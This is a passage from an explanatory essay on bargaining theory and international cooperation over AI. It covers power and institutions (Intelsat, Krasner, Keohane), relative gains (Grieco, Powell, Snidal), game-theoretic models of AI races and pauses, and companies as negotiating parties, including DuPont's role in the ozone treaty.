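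Two of Krasner's three uses of power are visible here. The United States influenced who took part, since it preferred to negotiate with a small group first and expected developing countries to accept its terms later. It also benefited from the rules, because the voting formula favoured it as the heaviest user of telephones. Another advantage was that it needed the agreement less than the Europeans, who could not build a system of their own.

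The United States still had less power than its technology suggests. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled it. The system also needed ground stations abroad, which foreign governments had to build or let Americans build. In return for their money, members got a share of the profits, free access to inventions and technical data, and contracts in proportion to their investment if their companies were competitive on price and quality.

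They also got a promise to renegotiate. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1 per cent at first; at least 50.5 per cent guaranteed | No more than 40 per cent, whatever its use of the system |
| Who managed the satellites | Comsat, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
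| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

An institutionalist can point out that the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat while still the leading member, because it had promised in 1964 to reopen the terms. This is a fair objection to a simple version of the power view, but the timing suited Washington. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, before the United States lost control of it. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, began only in 1971 and stayed small. The United States had majority control during the years that mattered most to it and accepted weaker terms afterwards, as it had expected to.

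Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business. ITSO, an intergovernmental body with 149 member states, still oversees the company (ITSO, 2018).

MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites. The only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines is Dutch, so the Netherlands could demand much more than Europe did over satellites in 1964.

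### Can anyone measure power before the result is known?

Krasner's critics can object that his argument is circular because it uses American power to explain why the United States gets its way, then treats getting its way as proof of that power. CORE Econ's *The rules of the game* defines power as the ability to get what one wants "in opposition to the intentions of others". This definition is sensible, but anyone who looks for power only in outcomes will find it in every agreement.

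Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring power before they predict the result. They could have counted satellites before anyone argued about remote sensing, and they could have seen in 1986 how much foreign banks needed New York and London. Fearon's measure, how much a side would lose without an agreement, also exists before the agreement, though it is harder to observe.

Evidence can contradict arguments about power, so they are not circular. In 1976 Krasner proposed that the world economy is most open while a dominant state is rising. Keohane (2010) points out in *Stephen Krasner* that this prediction was right in only three of the six periods Krasner examined, and that Krasner admitted it.

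The objection still applies when governments exert power through threats they never carry out. A common AI testing standard might reflect a private American threat, or it might be the best standard available, and the published text would look the same either way. Testing claims about power therefore requires other evidence, such as what each government first proposed and how much its position changed.

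### Gaining from tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by being unable to concede, so political constraints at home can help a government abroad. In the example of the countries with outside options of 40 and 10, suppose the weaker one's parliament will reject any share below 45. If the stronger country believes this, it should accept 55, since it would get only 40 without a deal. The weaker country then gets 45 instead of 35 because its negotiator can't accept less.

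This limits the power view, but the outside options still determine which deals are possible. No parliament can win the weaker country more than 60, because the stronger country would then do better alone. Between 10 and 60, domestic politics can matter a lot. The tactic also fails if both sides demand too much. If the stronger country's legislature insists on 60 and the weaker one's insists on 45, their demands add up to 105 and there is no deal.

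Domestic politics and power both contributed to the outcome in the Basel case. Pressure from Congress gave American officials a reason to demand an international standard, which other governments had reason to accept for the sake of access to American markets.

An AI treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so American negotiators could push for better terms by saying that the Senate would otherwise reject the deal. This tactic should help them more than their Chinese counterparts, because a Chinese leader could less plausibly claim that legislators at home would reject a deal. American strength in chips should also help American negotiators. If a treaty did favour the United States, we could not tell from its terms alone whether the Senate or the chips were the reason.

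### Blocs and holdouts

Weaker states sometimes do well by acting together. Governments allocate radio frequencies and satellite positions through the International Telecommunication Union, where each state has one vote. Krasner himself acknowledged that this gave poorer countries influence over the allocations that richer ones could not entirely ignore.

Kai-Uwe Schrogl later wrote a book-length study of satellite communications, and Hasenclever and colleagues report that it confirmed most of Krasner's observations. Schrogl also found that the leading states had accepted egalitarian principles because they assumed that only the detailed rules would matter in practice, but poorer states then rallied around those principles to demand different rules. Governments that sign loose promises to share the benefits of AI may one day be surprised by similar demands.

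A bloc also stops its members from undercutting one another. Suppose a country with an outside option of 40 needs only one partner to produce the gains of 100, and two candidates each have an outside option of 10. If they compete, they can bid each other down until the winner gets barely more than 10. If they bargain together, their joint outside option is 20 and the agreement adds 40. The Nash split gives them 40, or 20 each. CORE Econ's textbook describes a similar result in a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. Responders are more likely to accept a low offer when there are two of them instead of one.

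Krasner's defenders can fairly point to Schrogl's own conclusion that principles made reform easier, but that it would not have happened unless the poorer states had also grown materially stronger. Votes and slogans only helped those states use the power they had.

A country's leverage from holding out depends on whether the others can proceed without it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are far smaller than the United States or China, but each could seriously damage an agreement on chips by refusing to take part. Measuring power by population or armies would understate their power on this issue. A country with no chip factories or large data centres has much less to bargain with. If it refuses to join a compute cap, the cap will work almost as well without it, at least until someone offers to build a data centre there.

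### How far Krasner and Keohane disagree

Krasner and Keohane are closer than their labels suggest. Krasner conceded in 1991 that his argument does not contradict the explanation developed by Keohane and others, in which institutions supply missing information. Keohane replies that one could equally call Krasner's position "distributionally sensitive institutionalism". In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe (2005) also calls for a better balance between power and cooperation in the study of institutions.

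The difference in emphasis still affects which parts of a draft treaty people read first. Someone who follows Keohane will start with the inspection clauses, and someone who follows Krasner with the list of members and the voting rules.

Krasner was closer to Keohane's view in an earlier essay, where he compared power and institutions to two tectonic plates. Governments write rules that fit the distribution of power at the time. Power then shifts while the rules stay roughly the same, and the mismatch grows until it causes a sudden change. In the meantime, the rules can change what governments want and even how powerful they are. An AI agreement that based votes on each country's stock of chips in 2026 would develop this kind of mismatch if Chinese chip factories caught up. Its drafters could follow Intelsat's example and set a date for renegotiation at the start.

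## The view that rivals fear falling behind more than they value gains

The bargaining examples so far assumed that each government cares only about its own share. Realists, who see international politics as a contest for security among states that cannot trust one another, think governments also care how much their rivals get. Joseph Grieco made this case in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes his central claim that a state's fundamental goal is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Such a state will refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more.

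### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed the idea as U = V − k(W − V), where U is the deal's overall value to the state, V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap between the two gains.

Suppose country A would gain 4 from an agreement to share safety research and country B would gain 6. B gains 2 more than A, so for A, U = 4 − 2k. If k is 1, U is 2 and A accepts. If k is 3, U is −2 and A refuses, although it would have gained 4. A accepts only if k is below 2.

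The formula is milder than Grieco's prose, in which a state declines whenever its partner gains more. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 while its partner gains 60. With k at 0.7, the deal is still worth 0.5 to the state, so it accepts a very unequal bargain. Lieshout treats this as a flaw, but the formula seems more plausible than the prose. It also leaves room for agreement, because an equal division satisfies a state however high its k. The Nash split also satisfies it, since both sides gain the same amount over their outside options.

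Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens without a deal. A state may resent an ally's larger gains but still sign the alliance if it would not survive a common enemy alone.

Caring about the gap between countries' gains also makes cheating more tempting, even under an agreement that divides its gains equally. In the testing game, a country that skips tests alone gets 5 while its rival gets 0. If k is 1, that lead of 5 is added to the country's payoff, so skipping alone is worth 10, while the payoffs when both test or both skip stay the same. With a detection lag of one period, the discount factor needed to keep both countries testing rises from 0.50 to 0.78. In the version where skipping alone was worth only 2, any k above 0.5 makes cheating tempting again.

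### Why a verified deal could still fail

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, explains why states would care about who gains more. No state can be sure of another's intentions, all have some means of attack, and nobody will rescue a state that misjudges. Because wealth pays for weapons, even a trade deal can shift the military balance. Grieco thinks states mainly want to avoid falling behind, while Mearsheimer thinks they try to get ahead.

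If he is right, inspections solve only part of the problem. Even if inspectors could verify a compute cap perfectly, the leading country might still refuse to join, because it would have to stop at the cap while the follower caught up.

Mearsheimer says rivals can still strike deals that "roughly reflect the distribution of power", as the superpowers did in their Cold War arms control agreements.

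Mearsheimer's evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites Krasner's work on communications, Grieco's study of trade barriers between the United States and the European Community, and Michael Mastanduno's study of American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. The governments Krasner studied argued over which deal to choose, but they would also have done so if each cared only about its own gains. All three studies also cover trade or communications among allies, where military fear should be weakest. Mearsheimer agrees with a critic, Robert Powell, that fear for survival cannot explain the American and European trade talks, and instead explains them by economic rivalry and people's habit of comparing themselves with others.

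In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) reply that Mearsheimer treats a tendency as a universal rule. Mearsheimer writes that states must be motivated primarily by relative gains, then allows that this may not hold when the threat of war is low. Keohane had already conceded that he "did make a major mistake by underemphasizing distributive issues". He and Martin argue that unequal gains make institutions more useful, because institutions can show members how the gains are divided and help to even them out over time. Disclosing military spending is one example of how they can show this.

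Disclosure is reassuring if the rival is gaining less than feared, but it will make the fear worse if the figures show that the rival is pulling ahead.

### Snidal on numbers, Powell on force

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that the fear of falling behind shrinks as the number of states grows. With only two states, any ground one gains on the other is ground the other loses. With more states, a country can form coalitions for protection, and a deal can help it gain on everyone outside, even if its partner gains slightly more from it.

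An example simpler than Snidal's own model shows the effect. If A gains 4 and its only rival gains 6, A falls behind by 2. If A has four rivals and only one joins the deal and gains 6, the rivals gain 1.5 on average, which is 2.5 less than A. A might still worry about its partner, but it has three other countries to turn to.

Mearsheimer objects that past systems with several great powers usually had only five or six, often of very unequal strength. He also agrees with Grieco that Snidal's model assumes the parties share gains equally, which removes the gap the model was meant to study. Snidal accepted that relative gains are important when there are only two states.

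Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces concern about relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. A rival's extra gain matters if the rival can use it to attack. When the technology of war means an attacker would lose more than it gained, the gap does little harm and states can pursue their own gains. In Grieco's terms, k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, depends on what a rival can do with its extra gain.

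Mearsheimer answers that offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones and that Powell gives no historical examples. He adds that the superpowers competed hard for relative advantage during the Cold War, even though nuclear weapons made attack extremely dangerous. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco replies that Powell's model is constructive but leaves out other reasons for states to care about a gap in gains. Grieco thinks k, a state's sensitivity to such gaps, stays above zero even between allies.

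The four scholars disagree much more about how common the concern is than about when it should be strongest. Snidal expects it to matter when there are two main powers, and Powell expects it to matter when a state can turn a gain into military force. Frontier AI comes close to meeting both conditions. The United States and China have most of the frontier developers, and some people in both governments may believe that a lead in AI could become a decisive military advantage.

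Neither condition fully holds. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control parts of the chip supply, so the two leading countries have partners to win or lose. Even a large lead in AI might not let either of the two defeat another nuclear power.

If Powell is right, k should also vary within a single agreement. Sharing advice on how to stop a model from helping someone make a bioweapon carries little risk, because it adds little to a rival's military power. Sharing advanced chips is riskier, because they can train military models as well as civilian ones. This would be consistent with the US-China talks of 2026, which covered testing practices while Washington tightened its chip controls, but other explanations are also possible.

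### A race that both sides can lose

Grieco's formula measures the gap between two countries, and a catastrophe that ruined both would leave no gap. A large enough shared danger should therefore outweigh rivalry. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how large it would have to be. They model two states trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

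Each state either races or pauses. It can win safely, lose safely to its rival, or suffer a catastrophe along with everyone else. Four variables determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power and research.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
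- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which is worth 1. If C is 3, the catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, is meant to capture doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations somebody always wins, so σ really measures how far luck can outweigh a lead.

A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none.

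In an example with two equally capable states, a winner's advantage of 1 and σ at 0.1, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both pause, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or roughly 0.70 − 0.12C. The state therefore races if C is 1, because racing is worth 0.57, but keeps to the pause if C is 2, because racing is then worth only 0.45. The two options are worth the same when C is about 1.6.

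A state needs a much stronger reason to pause when its rival is already racing, because the rival will probably win and may cause the catastrophe anyway. Under the formulas in the paper's appendix, pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

These two thresholds separate three of the paper's four outcomes. If C is below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome is Trust, where each state does what it expects the other to do, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. If C is above 8.9, the outcome is Safe Harmony, where both states pause regardless of what they expect each other to do.

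The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one state is more capable than the other. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. If C is 3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, so the follower races.

Equal states with the same C could have kept a mutual pause. But if C is 5, the large gap makes a mutual pause the only stable outcome, while equal states could still end up racing. A government therefore can't assume that keeping its lead will make a pause easier, or that letting its rival catch up will.

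### How much depends on the assumed numbers

The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states, changing one assumption at a time. The k = 1 row adds Grieco's formula, in which each government also values being ahead of the other and dislikes being behind.

| Assumption changed | C at which a mutual pause becomes stable | C at which pausing alone pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
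| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ of 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| k = 1 | 5.8 | 27.6 |
| Catastrophic risk of 5 per cent | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Catastrophic risk of 30 per cent | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Risk of 5 per cent, with the original speed advantage | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| Risk of 30 per cent, with the original speed advantage | 0.3 | 3.1 |

Adding Grieco's concern more than triples both thresholds, so his argument still matters even when the danger is shared. But for any finite k, both governments would keep a mutual pause if C were large enough. A government that expects human extinction might put C in the hundreds, and one that expects an expensive accident might put it below 1, which is a far larger difference than any in the table.

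Raising the risk from 15 to 30 per cent makes pausing alone much less attractive, even though one would expect more danger to encourage caution. This happens because the same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. When the speed advantage stays fixed, as in the last two rows, greater danger makes both kinds of pause easier. Nobody has shown that risk and speed rise together in this way.

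The 15 per cent is a judgement informed by surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The median estimate for extinction is often about 5 per cent. None of these figures measures the quantity used in the model, which is how much danger a race adds compared with a pause.

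It makes an even more generous assumption about pausing, which is that a pause removes all the danger and one of the states still goes on to build superintelligence. That is closer to careful development than to the indefinite halt many supporters of a moratorium have in mind. If some danger remained after a pause, pausing would be worth less and the thresholds would rise.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the new testing institutes. These show that more people take the danger seriously, but they are poor evidence that any leader would give up a chance of supremacy to avoid it. The polls also don't cover opinion in China.

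### More than two players, and more than one will

In the model, both states have the same C. Suppose instead that A puts C at 10 and B puts it at 1. If they are equally capable, A will pause whatever B does, and B will race whatever A does. So evidence of danger that convinces only one side can leave that side behind without stopping the other from racing.

Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more states, while Snidal argues that more states make cooperation easier. These claims are compatible because Snidal treats additional states as potential allies against a rival that gains too much, whereas in a race each additional state could break the pause and cause the catastrophe. A third AI power could therefore make the United States and China less worried about each other's gains and still leave a pause less secure.

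More information may not help either. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which developers who know more about their rivals' progress may spend less on safety. They therefore expect a moratorium to be easier when states are unsure who leads. This is a problem for Keohane and Martin's argument, because the inspections that confirm a pause could also reveal who is ahead. Inspectors could reduce the problem by reporting only whether a country had broken the rules.

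The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American politicians face elections, which can reward choices that hurt the country later. A president might agree that C is 5 and still race, because the harm from falling behind could come before the next election and the catastrophe probably would not. Frontier developers also influence the choice, and they have their own reasons to race or pause.

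## The view that AI companies are parties in their own right

The United States can promise China that American developers will test their models, but staff at OpenAI or Google would have to run many of the tests. The companies hold the models, the results of their own tests and much of the compute. A government that signs a treaty for them is promising how they will behave, but it can see only part of what they do and can't compel them unless its own law gives it the power. Theories built for states usually leave out the negotiation between a government and its own developers.

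### Bargains among states and firms

Strange, Stopford and Henley (1991), in *Rival States, Rival Firms*, described diplomacy as triangular. Governments have always bargained with each other, but they also bargain with firms, and firms bargain among themselves. In *States, Firms and Diplomacy* (1992), Susan Strange urged scholars of international relations to study the two newer kinds of bargaining. According to Middlebury's *Strange*, a summary of that article, she did so because cheaper transport and communication let firms choose where to produce, so governments have to persuade them to come. Stopford (2005), in *Revisiting Rival States*, recalled that governments had gone from suspecting multinational companies to showering them with incentives.

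Agreements on AI involve all three kinds of bargaining. The US-China talks are between governments. At Bletchley, governments and developers endorsed the same testing plan. Two developers that agreed to slow down together would be bargaining as firms. The three kinds also affect one another. For example, if American developers refuse to delay a release and Congress passes no law requiring them to, American diplomats cannot offer China a delay.

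### How a host country gains leverage

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon argued that a foreign company's bargaining power fades after it invests. He called this the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a company that could invest in several countries gets generous terms at first. Once it has dug a mine, for example, it can't take the mine away, and the government can raise taxes or seize the property.

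Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a data centre costs 50 to build and will earn 100, while a site in another country would give the company a profit of 30. The host country gets nothing if the company goes elsewhere. Building in the host country yields a profit of 50, which is 20 more than the two sides would have otherwise, and the Nash split gives each side half of that 20. The company therefore makes a profit of 40 and the host collects 10 in tax.

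After construction, the company has spent the 50 and can recover only 20 if it leaves, by removing and selling the chips. The two sides now bargain over the whole 100, which is 80 more than they would get if the company left. The host's share rises from 10 to 40. The company keeps 60, a profit of only 10 after the cost of building. If it had expected this, it would have preferred the other site, so a government that wants more data centres has a reason not to demand a larger share from the first one.

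The evidence for Vernon's idea is strongest in mining and oil, but it is uneven even there. Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none. In manufacturing, and especially in high technology, researchers found that companies mostly kept their bargaining power. Foreign carmakers in Mexico gained power after they arrived, because local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them. Eden and colleagues therefore keep Vernon's view that goals, resources and constraints decide the bargain, but drop his assumption that the company's position weakens.

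A frontier developer resembles both the copper company and the carmaker. Its data centres are hard to move, though the chips inside are easier to move than a mine. The company can take its models out of the country on a disk, and a government that seizes the data centre will still want the company's next model. Hosting a data centre therefore gives a government some power over how much compute the company has there, but much less over what the company does with a model it has already trained.

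### What changes when the party is a company

A developer's outside options are to release a model without the tests or to move abroad. Governments can make both less attractive. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If releasing a month earlier is worth €200 million, the fine cancels out the gain from a three-month head start, but a company that expected tests to take six months might still skip them. Moving abroad is probably a weaker threat for an American developer than for a carmaker, because the developer would need advanced chips in its new country and the US government controls many exports of them.

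Companies also care about relative gains because they can lose customers to a rival, not because they fear invasion as states do. Any market share one company gains comes from the others. A testing rule that slows every developer equally leaves market shares roughly unchanged, but a rule with a fixed cost shifts them towards larger companies. Tests that cost €10 million take 0.05 per cent of a €20 billion turnover but 1 per cent of a €1 billion turnover, so the larger company may welcome the rule because it burdens its smaller rival more.

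The biggest difference between companies and states is that companies are subject to courts, so two companies in the same country can sign a contract and sue if the other breaks it. This ought to make a pact between American developers much easier to enforce than one between the United States and China. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so a court might strike down a pact to slow development instead of enforcing it. A pact between companies in different countries, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would also have no single court with authority over both.

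### Who writes private rules

Companies also help to write the rules that apply to them. *The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) maps voluntary schemes for regulating international business on a triangle whose corners are states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The closer a scheme is to a corner, the larger that group's share in running it. On this map, the network of AI institutes belongs near the states' corner, and the Bletchley testing plan belongs between states and firms. NGOs have no comparable share in either.

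In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010), Abbott and Snidal distinguish these schemes from technical standards, much as the cheating game is distinguished from the standards game. A technical standard becomes more attractive to a company as others join, while a scheme in which companies give something up for the public good does not. A common format for reporting test results could therefore spread by itself, while a promise to delay a dangerous model would need some outside pressure. Abbott and Snidal think governments should supply more of this pressure by convening, supporting and steering private schemes, an approach they call orchestration.

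Green (2013), in *Rethinking Private Authority*, asks where private rule-makers get their authority. Sometimes states delegate it, as when governments had private firms check projects that earned carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Sometimes private bodies write rules and persuade others to adopt them, which Green calls entrepreneurial authority. For example, two NGOs created the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the leading method by which companies count their emissions, while governments were still arguing about emissions trading. According to Green's summary in The Regulatory Review, delegation tends to occur when powerful states agree and a strong international body can supervise the private agents, while entrepreneurial authority tends to emerge when the states disagree or the body is weak.

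The accredited auditors in Scholefield and colleagues' draft treaty would have delegated authority. But the United States and China agree on little, and no strong international body supervises AI testing. Under these conditions, Green's theory suggests that developers and private evaluators will write many of the early rules themselves, which Green calls entrepreneurial authority. However, Green also found that entrepreneurial authority does not seem to arise to solve coordination problems, and choosing a common test method is largely a coordination problem.

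When companies take part in private rule-making, those from the most powerful country do not always win. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli studied the private body that sets accounting standards and the two that write 85 per cent of international product standards. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms and held over 200 interviews. They write in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that American interests tend to win in accounting and European interests in product standards. They attribute this to national organisations that learn of new proposals early and present a single position. Of these two fields, the United States has such organisations only in finance, and Europe only in product standards.

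This is difficult to explain with Krasner's argument, because American economic power was the same in both fields. On this evidence, a country with few frontier developers could shape an international testing standard if its companies and laboratories arrived early with an agreed draft. The finding may not fully apply to AI testing, because Büthe and Mattli chose fields in which one body had almost uncontested authority, and AI testing has no such body yet. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, also describe standards that prevail through market competition, as Microsoft Windows did. A testing method could spread the same way if enough customers asked for it, which would give the largest developers a clear advantage.

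### DuPont and the ozone layer

The clearest case of a company changing what governments could agree on is DuPont, which had over half of American production capacity for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and nearly a quarter of the world's. Manufacturers put these cheap, non-toxic chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

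Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe how DuPont at first lobbied against CFC regulation and warned of its cost, while promising to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Consumer companies then dropped CFC sprays, and the United States acted against the sprays while European governments did not. As a result, American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market. Regulation by one country turned out to be the worst result for DuPont, because its foreign rivals carried on as before.

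DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). It stopped in the early 1980s, when new estimates of ozone loss were lower and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules. British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In 1986 two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. One of them also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. That September, DuPont publicly supported international limits.

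By then DuPont also had a commercial reason to support a limit on CFCs. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a DuPont manager explains that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". CFCs earned little, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals to be able to make them. No customer would pay that price while CFCs were available, but under a limit they would have to, and most could afford it. If the coolant was 1 per cent of the cost of a refrigerator, a tenfold increase in its price would add only 9 per cent.

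Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by 2000. According to INSEAD, DuPont had wanted twenty to thirty years for the transition but supported the treaty, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

It is hard to tell how much of this was DuPont's doing, because the science, the threat of American law and the company's interests all changed within about two years. Events after 1987 are better evidence. Falkner reports that DuPont and the French company Atochem invested in HCFCs, substitutes that still do some damage to ozone, as well as in ozone-safe HFCs. Britain's ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. By the early 1990s, European governments other than France were pressing for an early end to some of the interim substitutes. The United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, was now more cautious.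 These governments had the same science, but their positions followed their own producers' investments.

Falkner calls this technological power. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on the producers to tell them how fast a phase-out could go. Governments negotiating over AI similarly depend on developers, for example to learn how long a thorough test takes. A developer with a good testing programme might also support a law that forces its rivals to build one. Unlike DuPont, however, a developer that slows down its most capable models has no obvious substitute to sell.

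### Two firms and a safety threshold

Developers might still slow down to protect their own future profits. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would do so without any government involvement. They wrote in September 2026, the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace frontier AI development.

In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, which covers both research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger until a firm's capability exceeds this safety threshold. After that, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk, λ, can rise as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for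 good. A firm that paces moves at speed g, which keeps its capability exactly at the threshold.

Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α measures how much the firm's own progress helps it, and β, which is smaller, measures how much its rival's progress hurts it. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and g = 0.6, with time measured in years. A firm that races for a year while its rival stands still raises its own profit by 35 per cent and cuts its rival's by about 10 per cent. If both race for a year, each firm's profit grows by about 22 per cent.

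Now compare two firms that start level on the safety threshold and pace forever with the same two firms racing forever. A profit that starts at 1, grows at a steady rate and is discounted at rate r is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β), so each firm's future is worth:

P = 1/[r − g(α − β)]

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms may lose everything at rate λ. That risk works like extra discounting:

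R = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, so r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ. The discount rate cancels out and leaves:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. In the example, the right side is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08.

The derivation treats λ as constant, but in the full model it can rise as the firms get further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an effective hazard, λ_eff, which is the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the changing risk. The condition becomes λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

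### Why the better outcome may not happen

This inequality compares two futures for the two firms together. It doesn't show that either firm would choose pacing by itself, because each controls only its own speed.

If the inequality fails, pacing cannot last, because a firm that races does at least as well as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. If it holds, pacing can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, but so can racing. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race. If the leader also races, its profit grows at α − β, and it faces the risk λ_eff. If it paces for a while, it avoids the risk, but its profit grows at only gα − β. The leader therefore gains by slowing down alone only if λ_eff is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.12 in the example. This threshold is higher than 0.08 because a firm that slows down alone doesn't benefit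 from restraint by its rival.

The two thresholds divide the possibilities into three regions. The table uses a discount rate of 0.25.

| λ_eff | Value to each firm if both pace | Value to each firm if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (below 0.08) | 7.7 | 10.0 | Racing; lasting joint pacing is not possible |
| 0.10 (between 0.08 and 0.12) | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
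| 0.15 (above 0.12) | 7.7 | 5.0 | Pacing; constant racing is not possible |

These regions apply to firms that respond only to the current state of capability and safety. The middle region resembles the Trust outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model, and it is where talks between companies could help most. Fiercer competition widens this region. If β rises to 0.25, the lower threshold falls to 0.02 while the upper one stays at 0.12.

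Even above the upper threshold, the firms may not start pacing immediately. If capability is already ahead of safety, they have to pause until safety catches up, with no growth and continued danger in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 0.10, two level firms following the pacing strategy would wait if safety needed less than about eight months to catch up, and would otherwise race. At 0.15, they would wait up to 22 months. A pause is therefore easier to arrange early, before the gap has grown.

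Company self-interest might also give everyone else little protection. In the example, the firms sustain pacing only once racing carries a risk of about 8 per cent a year of losing their whole business. Most people would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

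### Hidden models

The analysis so far has assumed that each firm can see its rival's progress. In practice, developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when the company deploys it, which is also when the model starts to earn money and create risk.

Suppose both firms pace, and each plans to race forever if it sees the other cheat. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of 1 − g for each year it goes undetected, or 0.4 after one year in the example. Its rival can't close the gap by racing, because both firms are then moving at full speed, so the cheating firm keeps its lead until a disaster. A lag in detection therefore does more lasting damage here than in the repeated testing game described earlier, where cheating helped only until the other side noticed.

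The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard, pacing holds with a lag of up to five years when λ is 0.10, but only up to one year when λ is 0.085. Below 0.08 no lag is short enough, and from 0.12 upwards pacing can hold with any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. Joint racing also remains a possible equilibrium at every lag, under the somewhat looser test that Fudenberg and Koh use for hidden models.

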